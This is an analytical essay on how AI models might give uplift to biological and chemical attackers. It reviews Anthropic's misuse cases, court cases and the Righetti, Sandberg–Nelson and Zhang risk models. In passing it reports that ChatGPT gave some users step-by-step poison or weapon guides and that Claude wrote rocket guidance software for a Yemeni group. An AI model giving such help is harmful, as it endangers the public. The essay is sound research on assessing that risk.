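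The two sides also disagree about secrecy. Hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme, as Koblentz accepts, but a scientist may equally do it to use a good tool that is unavailable at home. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as their American and European counterparts. This explains the hidden locations well, but not why the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, since that did nothing to secure access to Claude. The researcher may only have been protecting unpublished results or following a confidentiality rule, though.

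Koblentz's argument is stronger on the public evidence. The cases show that scientists at state-linked institutions want American models enough to break the rules to use them, and that some of these scientists' research could be misused. Anthropic itself presents the cases as evidence of this, not of an imminent threat to which Claude is contributing.

Other critics were more concerned that Anthropic had acted voluntarily than with what the scientists intended. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for finding and publishing the cases but said that no US government policy required developers to assess their models for such risks. Common Dreams quoted a similar complaint from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman. Voluntary disclosure also limits what anyone can learn about who misuses AI, because the available record consists of what one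 company chose to release.

### Who is missing from the record

Anthropic describes all the cases in its report as the most notable and novel it found, and warns that they are not typical of misuse. Five striking examples chosen by one company cannot show what share of worrying users are scientists.

Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity is more useful because it had a fixed period and a stated target. The company looked at use associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say how many fell into each group. The result still suggests that most biology done with Claude is harmless, even among the users the company has most reason to suspect. It provides no evidence about novices, because a search that starts from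 a list of state institutions would not find a student working alone.

Novices do ask chatbots for help making weapons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since about the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

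These figures need as much caution as Anthropic's. They combine biological weapons with poisons, and the people who asked may include novelists, testers and the curious as well as would-be attackers. Instructions simple enough for a schoolchild to follow may also be wrong, as they often were for the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. But the reports show why a lack of novices in case studies is weak evidence that novices are rare. Someone who openly asks for a weapon is likely to be refused or banned within minutes, which leaves investigators little to write about, while a scientist who works with a model for weeks leaves thousands of messages.

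A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 novices ask for dangerous help openly and 20 scientists ask for it during their research. If the developer stops 99 per cent of the novices at once and investigates everyone else, its files will contain 10 novices and 20 scientists. Two thirds of the recorded users will be scientists, although scientists made up only 2 per cent of those who asked.

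The record probably misses many unskilled people because developers stop them early, and some highly skilled people because nobody has a reason to investigate them. Location helped Anthropic identify or ban the users in its five cases, but a malicious biologist at a respected university in a permitted country would break no location rule, and their questions might look exactly like a colleague's.

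Research on extremists' use of AI has a similar bias. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist spaces, which concluded that these groups use AI to produce and spread propaganda on a larger scale. A collection of published content would contain mostly propaganda whatever else the groups used AI for, because they would be unlikely to post private conversations about subjects such as poisons. Propaganda may well be their main use of AI, but this analysis can't establish that.

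### Court cases from 2025 and 2026

Criminal investigations could fill some of these gaps, because police can read a suspect's messages and establish their intent. These investigations have produced very little so far. The Gujarat ricin plot appears to be the only prosecution from 2025 or 2026 in which someone allegedly used an AI system while seeking a CBRN weapon.

WaterISAC's *Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) alleges that the main accused, the doctor from Hyderabad, used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. It is a security firm's analysis written in the month of the arrests, and published accounts of the charges do not mention AI. Alexe calls this an early example of a plotter using AI in a toxin plot, but relies on the same analysis, so the claim has only one source.

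If the claim is right, ChatGPT probably made little difference. WaterISAC attributes the detailed instructions for preparing the poison to the doctor's handler in Islamic State's Afghan branch, and the doctor was also using ordinary search engines for the same purpose as the chatbot. In ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, a police source said that the accused had only started the process, but that it "seemed to be perfect". The police were still waiting for laboratory results, so that last remark deserves little weight. Plotters were attempting ricin long before chatbots existed, and Alexe cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

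The doctor also ran a small restaurant with two or three employees. His two co-accused had studied at religious schools and did odd jobs, according to ThePrint. Police say the pair scouted possible targets and moved weapons, and that they did not know the doctor. Of the three, the alleged user of the AI system was the one with a medical degree, so he is more like the virologist in Aum Shinrikyo than an untrained beginner.

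In April 2026 police in Wisconsin arrested a staff scientist at a university influenza institute. UW–Madison's *Information about research employee arrest* (2026) states that prosecutors accuse him of adding small amounts of common laboratory chemicals to the water bottle and belongings of a colleague he had a dispute with. Fox News reported an allegation that he had used ChatGPT in the plot. Few people would call this a CBRN attack, because it was an alleged attempt to harm one person with common chemicals. He more closely resembles the insiders who appear so often in the criminal record, such as the Dallas hospital technician.

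A careless search for cases would turn up several others that don't belong. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an Ohio man pleaded guilty to threatening public officials, sometimes in letters containing a white powder, which he described in some cases as ricin. According to the Justice Department, he asked ChatGPT what charges and sentence he might face for his crimes and what to expect in prison. A count of cases that mention both ricin and a chatbot would include him, although he was sending hoaxes and asking for something closer to legal advice.

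Bombings also need to be considered separately from biological and chemical attacks. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports that India's National Investigation Agency, in its case over the fatal car blast at Delhi's Red Fort, accuses a man of using ChatGPT to research explosive rockets. The blast came within days of the Gujarat arrests, and the same agency brought charges in both cases, but police found no link between them. Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm* describes evidence that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, use language models to plan operations and design bombs. Both reports are evidence that violent people will ask AI for technical help, but not evidence about biological or chemical weapons, which demand different skills and materials. The Defence24 article also criticises Europol's latest terrorism report for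 neglecting chemical and biological agents and paying too little attention to AI, so official European reporting adds little evidence about AI's use for these weapons.

One uncertain case is too little evidence to show which kind of attacker AI helps most. The shortage of cases also does not show that AI has helped nobody, because trials take years and a prosecutor who has a confession and records of a suspect's purchases may not need the chat history.

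### Why skill may matter less in hacking than in a laboratory

There are far more records of misuse for cyberattacks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. They then asked whether technically skilled users scored higher.

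Skill was a weak guide to risk. When the researchers removed it from the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, its correlation with the score's other components was 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in those components. The number of techniques someone used was no better a guide. High-risk users stood out mainly because they asked the model for hands-on help inside networks they had already broken into. The proportion of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

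Guru and colleagues conclude that the line between low-risk and high-risk users is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning the ability to set up AI agents that carry out many stages of an attack. Their data give better support for a weak link with skill than for a change over time, because they have no comparable figures from before people used AI. The score measures how concerning an account is, and the researchers say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also includes the model's contribution, which could be smaller for an expert who needs less help, and that alone would weaken the correlation with skill.

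Even if skill has lost most of its importance in hacking, there are good reasons to doubt that the same is true of laboratory work. An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself because the whole task happens on computers. It can run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds, at almost no cost. In a laboratory, somebody has to obtain and handle materials, and may wait days to learn that a step has failed. Even then, a dish of dead cells may not show what went wrong.

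A conventional weapons case in Anthropic's September report shows the same difference between software and physical work. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group already had relevant expertise and hardware, but its test firing appears to have failed. Its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

The comparison with hacking is more relevant to the parts of biology that people do on a computer. The venom and toxin researchers were designing molecules, and a model can propose, score and revise a design without a laboratory. Skill could become less important in this kind of work before it does in laboratory work. Someone would still have to make and test the molecule, unless an automated laboratory could do both. With such a laboratory, a model might get results without relying on a beginner to carry out the experiment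 or observe what happened.

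## Risk models that count attackers by type

Because there are so few recorded cases, analysts also compare attackers using risk models, which combine the number of people of each type with how likely they are to try and to succeed. Righetti's model, built for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, covers only attacks with a contagious virus by individuals or groups of up to five. It defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

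### Six factors multiplied together

For each group of potential attackers, the calculation is:

expected deaths a year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

*A* is the number of people with a given education and enough money to make an attempt. *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, counting anyone who puts in at least a month of effort. *E* is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

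The table gives the central values without advanced AI, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The last column is Righetti's rating of how much evidence is available.

| Factor | Biologists with doctorates | STEM graduates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, people | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | High |
| *L*, laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | Low |
| *O*, operational success | 67% (40–100%) | 33% (10–70%) | Medium |
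| *R*, rate of trying, per million a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | Low |
| *E*, chance of an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | The same | Low |
| *D*, deaths | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | The same | High |

The population figures come mainly from education statistics. American universities award about 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti multiplied this by 25 years, by 0.6 for the share of graduates who could afford $10,000 to $100,000 of equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is about 23 million, which he rounded to 20 million. The estimate of deaths comes from natural epidemics, since nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic on this scale.

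Success in the laboratory is much less certain. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed using online courses. The only earlier numerical estimate he found put the chance of success at up to 5 per cent for novices and 55 to 75 per cent for highly skilled individuals.

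To estimate the chance of operational success, he looked at other difficult crimes. Of 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War, two injured or killed the target, while 18 of 23 major heists succeeded. He estimated that about 20 per cent of novices in general would succeed, then raised the figure because anyone who had already made a virus would probably be unusually capable. His estimate of the chance of an epidemic relies partly on private conversations with experts, and he withheld some details as too sensitive to publish.

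### Biologists and graduates compared

In the AI scenario, Righetti imagines an AI that coaches people in laboratory work and planning, and he defines it by its results in two tests. In a three-month laboratory trial, it raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. In the second test, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. Multiplying the first four factors gives the expected number of attacks a year, where an attack is an attempt that ends in the release of a virus.

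| | Biologists, baseline | Graduates, baseline | Biologists, with AI | Graduates, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 150,000 | 20 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 40% | 11% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| People able to carry out an attack | 20,100 | 66,000 | 40,200 | 726,000 |
| Rate of trying, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Attacks a year | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.044 |

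At baseline, biologists account for three times as many attacks as graduates, although fewer biologists could carry one out. Graduates account for more than three times as many attacks as biologists once both groups have AI. Attacks by the model's third group, the 200 million people with neither qualification, rise from 0.0007 a year to 0.013 with AI, slightly more than the biologists' total.

Operational success stays the same in the AI scenario, even though half of that scenario is help with planning. Righetti assumes this help is roughly offset by the lower natural ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage.

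The operational row in Righetti's summary table is almost certainly mislabelled as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". A more detailed table labels nearly the same figures as a success rate, and Righetti explains that biologists should do better because they have more believable reasons for ordering materials. Taken literally, the summary label would give biologists a 33 per cent chance of success and graduates a 67 per cent chance. The baseline figures would then be 0.003 attacks a year for biologists and 0.004 for graduates, so graduates would lead even without AI. The graduates' figure is also inconsistent. It is 33 per cent in the summary, 26 per cent in the detailed tables and 50 per cent in the accompanying text. Using 26 per cent would not change which group leads in either scenario.

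Multiplying the rounded figures in the summary table does not reproduce all of Righetti's published totals. Across all three groups, the calculation gives about 150,000 people able to carry out an attack at baseline and 4,300 expected deaths a year, while Righetti published 89,000 and 2,000. For the AI scenario, it gives 1.4 million people and 34,000 deaths, against his 981,000 and 14,000. The annual chance of an epidemic is closer, at 0.17 per cent against his 0.15 at baseline, and 1.4 per cent against his 1.05 with AI. One reason for the differences is that the table doubles the third group's laboratory success, from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. Another is that his totals are medians from 100,000 simulations, each using values drawn at random from the ranges, and the median of a product can differ a good deal from the product of the central values. The hand calculation is good enough for comparing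 groups, but the simulations are the better source for totals.

### How many people would try

The switch from biologists to graduates depends heavily on how often people attempt an attack, for which there is little evidence. Righetti judged whether starting an epidemic was likely to be more or less common than other rare acts, including mass shootings, serial murder, murder-suicides by pilots and plots against presidents. He also estimated how many people hold beliefs that might justify killing on this scale and how many of them might act. Both methods require a lot of guesswork.

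If the rate in the table applies to all 20 million graduates, an average of 0.6 would begin a serious attempt each year, or 18 over 30 years. A search of known cases found only about two in 30 years in which someone with a STEM degree might have tried to cause an epidemic if it had been feasible. The rate may be too high, or most attempts may go unnoticed. Public records suggest that someone in the United States is caught possessing or seeking ricin about once every three years, but some specialists told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intend to use it.

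The rate in his appendix is about one in a billion, a thirtieth of the figure in the table. The next table shows the ranking under different rates. The biologists' rate stays fixed in every row except the second, and AI doubles the graduates' rate in every row, as it does in the model.

| Assumption | Rate for biologists and graduates, per million | Attacks a year at baseline | Attacks a year with AI | Who leads |
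|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary table | 0.3 and 0.03 | 0.006 and 0.002 | 0.012 and 0.044 | Biologists, then graduates |
| Both groups equally likely to try | 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.0006 and 0.002 | 0.002 and 0.044 | Graduates in both |
| Appendix rate for graduates only | 0.3 and 0.001 | 0.006 and 0.00007 | 0.012 and 0.001 | Biologists in both |
| Typical answers in a survey of forecasters | 10 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.007 | 0.4 and 0.15 | Biologists in both |

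Biologists account for more of the risk than graduates at baseline if they are more than about 3.3 times as likely to attempt an attack, and in the AI scenario if they are more than 18 times as likely. In the summary table, they are ten times as likely at baseline and five times as likely in the AI scenario. If the appendix rate applied to graduates and the biologists' rate fell by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same but the total risk would be a thirtieth as large.

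Righetti treats the survey answers in the last row as an upper bound because he found some of the rates absurdly high. The experts he asked to review the model also disagreed about whether people with technical degrees were more or less likely to become radicalised. Four argued that they were less likely, and two argued the opposite.

Raising ability and willingness together also adds more expected deaths than the two changes add separately. In his simulations, raising only graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of trying to one per million left them below 33,000. Making both changes raised them above 100,000.

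### How long attackers persist

Laboratory success depends on how long people keep working. Righetti estimates that of every 100 people who spend a month on such a project, about 32 would spend three months, 16 six months, eight a year and four two years. Roughly half drop out each time the required effort doubles. The estimates are less certain for longer periods, and the range for a full year is two to 30 people in 100.

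These estimates draw on 13 plots involving CBRN weapons, 14 other plots by lone attackers, research on how terrorists prepare, and a survey. Data on how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses provided a rough check. The plots are imperfect evidence because police ended many of them before anyone lost interest. On the other hand, someone who gives up after a few weeks may never appear in a database.

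The median respondent in the survey gave a STEM graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of making a virus after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. Combining these chances with the dropout estimates, and assuming that everyone who leaves before three months fails, gives an average for all who start:

(16% × 0.8%) + (8% × 3.5%) + (8% × 7%) ≈ 1%

The three terms cover people who leave between three and six months, people who leave between six months and a year, and people who stay for at least a year. The last group makes up only one in twelve of those who start but more than half of those who succeed. An evaluator who assumes a novice with a year available, as Anthropic's earlier policy did, is therefore describing an unusual attacker, but one from the group that accounts for most successes without AI.

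AI could change this by speeding up the work. Suppose a system let graduates do in three months what now takes a year, and in six weeks what now takes six months. About a third would then stay long enough to have the 7 per cent chance, and the group's average would rise from 1 to almost 4 per cent, still well below the 11 per cent in the AI scenario. Righetti concludes that, to have a large effect on graduates as a whole, a system would have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

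His own scenario may not allow enough for dropouts. It adds the trial's ten-point gain to the graduates' 1 per cent, but people in a trial have a laboratory, a budget and a financial incentive to keep going for three months. If only the 32 per cent who would last that long on their own received the gain, the graduates' laboratory success rate would be about 4 per cent. They would then account for 0.017 attacks a year instead of 0.044, still more than the biologists' 0.012 but by a much smaller margin. This adjustment could be too large, since anyone who continued for longer might gain more than ten points.

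### Reviews and forecasting surveys

The panel that reviewed the model in spring 2025 had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who had helped count past chemical and biological attackers, and Kathleen Vogel, who had studied the hands-on skill used in the poliovirus synthesis. Each panelist was asked to spend about five hours replacing Righetti's figures with their own.

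The panel's median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 per cent at baseline to 0.6 per cent in the AI scenario, somewhat below his figures. The experts expected far fewer newly capable people than he did. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold, while his rose elevenfold. Individual answers varied so much that some experts' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap. The similarity between the panel's median risk estimates and his is also weak confirmation, because the experts had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning.

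One reviewer thought biologists with doctorates could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates, for example by choosing and handling a virus better. The model, however, uses the same chance of an epidemic and the same number of deaths for every group. If an attack by a biologist were on average only four times as deadly as one by a graduate, biologists would account for more expected deaths than graduates even in the AI scenario. The archetype with the most attacks may therefore not be the one that causes the most harm.

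*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked a larger group, 46 experts, to estimate the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models acquired several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Righetti reports that the estimate was about 2 per cent in the scenario closest to his own.

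His estimates are similar to the survey's, but the two are not directly comparable. The survey's figures should be higher because it included laboratory accidents and did not limit the attackers to small groups, but lower because its death threshold was ten times as high. He also helped to run the survey and used its answers to choose several of the model's inputs, so the agreement is not independent support.

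When Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the result of Active Site's trial and one another's predictions, the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk converged and fell slightly. The forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. In the model's summary table, multiplying the graduates' laboratory success alone by five raises total attacks only 1.9-fold, because most baseline attacks come from biologists, whose success does not change. This close match is encouraging, though the forecasters were considering outbreaks from all human causes.

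### Hobbyists, researchers and governments

An earlier model, from Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), compared a wider range of attackers, including biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. It treated an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them.

A simplified example shows how the number of steps affects the result. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, 100 researchers each have a 50 per cent chance, and one government programme has a 95 per cent chance. If everyone tries once, the expected number of successes for each type is the number of actors multiplied by their chance per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

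| Steps | Hobbyists | Researchers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In Sandberg and Nelson's model, a two-step attack is most likely to come from hobbyists, a four-step attack from researchers, and a ten-step attack from the government. They concluded that the perpetrator of a biological attack would probably be powerful, but that weaker actors could quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps fell. An AI system that removed steps would shift the risk toward weaker actors in this way even if it helped everyone equally.

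When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. Suppose the two-step attack had a third step that 0.01 per cent of hobbyists, 1 per cent of researchers and 95 per cent of government programmes could complete. The expected successes would fall to 0.01 for hobbyists, 0.25 for researchers and 0.86 for the government, so the government would lead after only three steps. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged that one much harder step might overturn their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat. The dispute over tacit knowledge is largely about whether such a step exists.

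Neither the example nor the published summary of their model includes a separate estimate of how often each kind of actor would attempt an attack. A government may be able to make a virus but have strong reasons not to release one that could infect its own population. The comparison is therefore clearer about which actors could succeed than about which would attack.

### What the model leaves out

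Righetti excludes states, groups of more than five, anyone directed by a terrorist organisation, and weapons that do not spread from person to person. These limits rule out Aum Shinrikyo, the Rajneeshees, al-Qaeda and Islamic State because of their size or organisation, and the anthrax letters because anthrax is not contagious. He chose contagious viruses because they could kill the most people. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them.

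That is a reasonable way to choose a subject for a detailed study, but the study cannot then show that lone attackers are the greatest threat. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that built the Nevada plant, who argue that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects states and terrorist groups. Righetti says that these threats need separate analysis, so the criticism applies less to him than to anyone who treats his total as the whole biological risk from AI.

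### Whether the numbers are too precise

Critics often object that such models make guesses look like measurements. Righetti acknowledges that analysts of nuclear terrorism have used similar models to reach vastly different conclusions. It also takes a long time to correct a bad estimate of a rare event from experience. Ten years without an epidemic attack have a probability of 98.5 per cent if the annual chance of one is 0.15 per cent, and 90 per cent if it is 1.05 per cent, so a decade without an attack would barely help distinguish the two estimates. Multiplying several uncertain factors adds another problem, and one reviewer complained of losing track of their own opinion while working through the steps.

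Righetti replies that developers and governments must make decisions despite the uncertainty, and that a simple model at least exposes the assumptions behind those decisions. He published ranges as well as central estimates, and an online version where readers can enter their own figures. This is a good defence of using the model to find out which assumptions matter. Without the model, few people would notice that the case for worrying more about graduates than biologists depends heavily on how often each group attempts an attack.

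The defence is weaker when the total is used to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in the AI scenario at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But his 90 per cent range for deaths in that scenario runs from about 1,000 to 305,000 a year, or roughly $9 billion to $2.7 trillion at the same value per life. The low end would probably not meet the definition, while the high end would exceed it many times over.

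## Describing attackers by attributes instead of labels

Righetti's model sorts potential attackers mainly by education. If two graduates both exceed a minimum budget, it puts them in the same group even if one has rich backers and access to a laboratory and the other has neither. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six separate attributes and recording the description before a test begins. Zhang's scheme, which comes from a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers cyberattacks as well as CBRN weapons.

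### Six attributes and 29 tiers

Zhang looked for attributes that recurred in earlier work and would help someone cause harm with an AI system. The main sources were two RAND reports, one on the theft of AI models and one on testing AI agents in biology, along with an analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction and a well-known description of the stages of a cyberattack. Each attribute has five tiers, except operational infrastructure, which has four.

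| Attribute | Meaning | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using, running or modifying AI models | Uses existing apps | Achieves things with AI that specialists thought impossible | A cybersecurity standard for describing attackers |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the relevant science before any help from AI | None | Intuitive mastery | Research on learning and tacit knowledge |
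| Organizational capacity | Structure of the group | One to four people who share all the work | 100 or more, with ways to keep knowledge when members leave | A study of 254 terrorism cases |
| Operational infrastructure | Facilities, equipment and materials already at hand | What anyone can buy or download | Large, permanent facilities | Who can get access, who has control, and scale |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Costs of past attacks |
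| Time horizon | Duration, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | Terrorists' planning times and hackers' time inside networks |

"Technical sophistication" refers only to skill with AI, so a leading virologist who only types questions into a chatbot is in the lowest tier. This skill needs its own row because users who have it can get more out of the same model. Chan and colleagues note that software built around a model to let it plan and use tools can make it more capable and produce help that the model alone would withhold.

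The money and time tiers are based on records of real attacks. Nearly all of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, which puts them in the bottom two tiers. The attacks of September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money and fall in the third. Zhang based the time tiers on 272 American terrorism cases, the ones with usable dates out of 1,360. A quarter took 20 days or less, and another quarter took more than nine months. These records cover terrorism in general, so they are a weak guide to the cost or duration of a biological weapons project. The top time tier is also very broad, covering everything from six months up.

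### Writing the profile before the test

One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and pursues the plan for several months. Because this person already has much of the scientific knowledge, Zhang suggests recruiting study participants with doctorates instead of second-year undergraduates, and focusing the tests more on whether the model helps with planning than on whether it can supply facts.

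Other profiles would lead to different tests. An evaluator could represent an organised group by having several people divide the work over many sessions. For an attacker with partial knowledge, the evaluator could supply the steps that the attacker would manage anyway, so that participants do not fail before reaching the part where AI might matter. To represent a patient attacker, participants would need enough time to get used to the equipment before the measured work begins.

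Under Zhang's proposal, a developer would publish its profiles in its safety framework, and each system card would explain how the tests dealt with all six attributes. An independent body would check that the tests matched the profiles and record both in a public register. Economists already register trials this way, and the date proves they wrote the plan before they knew the results. A developer that registered its profiles before testing could not decide, after participants scored surprisingly well, that those participants were too skilled to count as novices. Developers would not have to agree on which attackers matter, but outsiders could see where their profiles differed.

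Zhang's microbiologist also shows how hard it is to apply the tiers consistently. Zhang describes this person as having little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, which matches the lowest tier, but assigns the second, which is meant for people who run their own models. Readers can catch this mistake because the tiers have definitions, whereas a label such as "expert" has none to check against. But if Zhang can misplace an invented attacker, two evaluators may well disagree about a real one, and Zhang reports no test of how often they would.

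### Three simpler scales

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights instead ranks attackers on a single scale. It acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, but deliberately combines these attributes so that companies can match each level of attacker with a level of defence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scale for protecting the research ideas behind AI models.

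Two other scales concern biological weapons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published attacker profiles in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adapted them into four profiles. In work for GovAI, Righetti sets out five tiers, although his risk model covers only individuals and very small groups. The rows below show the order within each scale, but attackers in the same row are not necessarily equivalent.

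| Level | RAND: theft of a model | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as adapted by Shanghai AI Lab | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise; several days; $1,000 | Novices with less than undergraduate-level biology; home equipment | One to five people with at most an undergraduate degree; home set-up; $10,000 to $1 million |
| 2 | One capable professional; several weeks; $10,000 | A lone specialist with postdoctoral expertise; limited facilities | One to five people with relevant PhDs; perhaps a university facility; $10,000 to $1 million |
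| 3 | Ten experienced professionals; several months; $1 million. Also insiders | Tens of researchers; perhaps a university laboratory | Up to tens of relevant PhDs; a moderately sophisticated facility; $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions; a year; $10 million; state support | Hundreds of researchers; facilities like a biotechnology company's | More than tens of relevant PhDs; purpose-built facilities; $10 million to $1 billion |
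| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge; years; $1 billion | None | A world-class team; the best facilities; $100 million to $10 billion |

A biology graduate working alone fits GovAI's lowest tier but no profile in Shanghai AI Lab's version, because a graduate is too educated to be a novice and falls well short of postdoctoral expertise. Shanghai AI Lab's version therefore leaves out the STEM graduate, the attacker that several developers worry about most. According to Shanghai AI Lab, experts expected a model with expert-level scientific knowledge to give considerable uplift to attackers in the three more skilled profiles, but it is unclear whether a graduate would get that uplift too.

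The budget ranges for GovAI's tiers overlap, so a group's budget alone often isn't enough to identify its tier. South Africa's biological weapons programme cost an estimated $30 million and Iraq's $80 million, and both sums fit the third and fourth tiers. Budgets are also a poor guide to states because, as RAND points out, a government that has already paid for its tools and staff can mount one more operation for much less than a newcomer could.

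RAND's third level includes both a criminal syndicate and a disgruntled employee, who has far less money and skill but already has access to the model. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. This grouping helps a company plan its security, but it wouldn't help someone predict what each attacker could do with dangerous biological knowledge.

### Four attackers compared

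The next table applies Zhang's tiers to the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial, two historical attackers and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. "Blank" means Anthropic's threshold gives no information. The entries for Ivins assume the FBI was right about him.

| Attribute | Active Site participants | Aum Shinrikyo | Bruce Ivins | Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
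| Technical sophistication | Mostly tier 1: chatbots, with four hours' training | Does not apply, since no such AI existed | Does not apply, since no such AI existed | Blank |
| Prior domain knowledge | Tier 1 or 2: at most two weeks' practice in the main techniques | About tier 3 in biology and tier 4 in chemistry | Tier 4 or 5: decades of anthrax research | Tiers 1 to 3, depending on the degree subject, which is blank |
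| Organizational capacity | Tier 1: each worked alone | Tier 3 for the inner circle; tier 5 for the whole cult | Tier 1: alone | "Individuals or groups"; size blank |
| Operational infrastructure (four tiers) | Tier 2: a laboratory that the trial provided | Tier 3 or 4: its own production sites | Tier 2: his employer's laboratory and bacteria | Blank |
| Financial capacity | Does not apply, since the trial supplied materials | Tier 5: about $60 million | Tier 1: almost no money of his own | Blank |
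| Time horizon | Tier 4: eight weeks | Tier 5: about five years | Probably tier 3: weeks | Blank |

Anthropic's threshold leaves four of the six rows blank and only partly fills the other two. A student with a free month and a graduate with $1 million and two years to spend would both fit it, although a model might help one far more than the other.

The table also shows why nobody should add up the tiers. Aum ranks above Ivins in organisation, infrastructure, money and time, but its biological attacks harmed nobody, while the anthrax letters killed five people. The infrastructure row is misleading even on its own. Zhang ranks facilities an attacker controls above those that belong to somebody else, which puts Aum's sites ahead of the Army laboratory, but only the laboratory had a strain that could kill. This case supports Zhang's warning that no single tier should determine the overall risk.

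One advantage of broad tiers is that they can be applied even when records are poor. Righetti puts Aum's spending on all weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, while Zhang gives $69 million for the sarin programme alone. The sarin programme can't have cost more than all the weapons together, so at least one estimate is wrong, but Aum belongs in the top tier under either.

### What the labels leave out

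The word "novice" describes only a lack of training, though people usually picture a novice as poor, impatient and alone. GovAI's non-experts can have up to $1 million, enough to hire a trained biologist, who might not know the purpose of the work. Zhang's financial attribute includes paying for staff and outside services. Active Site studied a much narrower group of novices, who worked alone for eight weeks and could not pay for advice.

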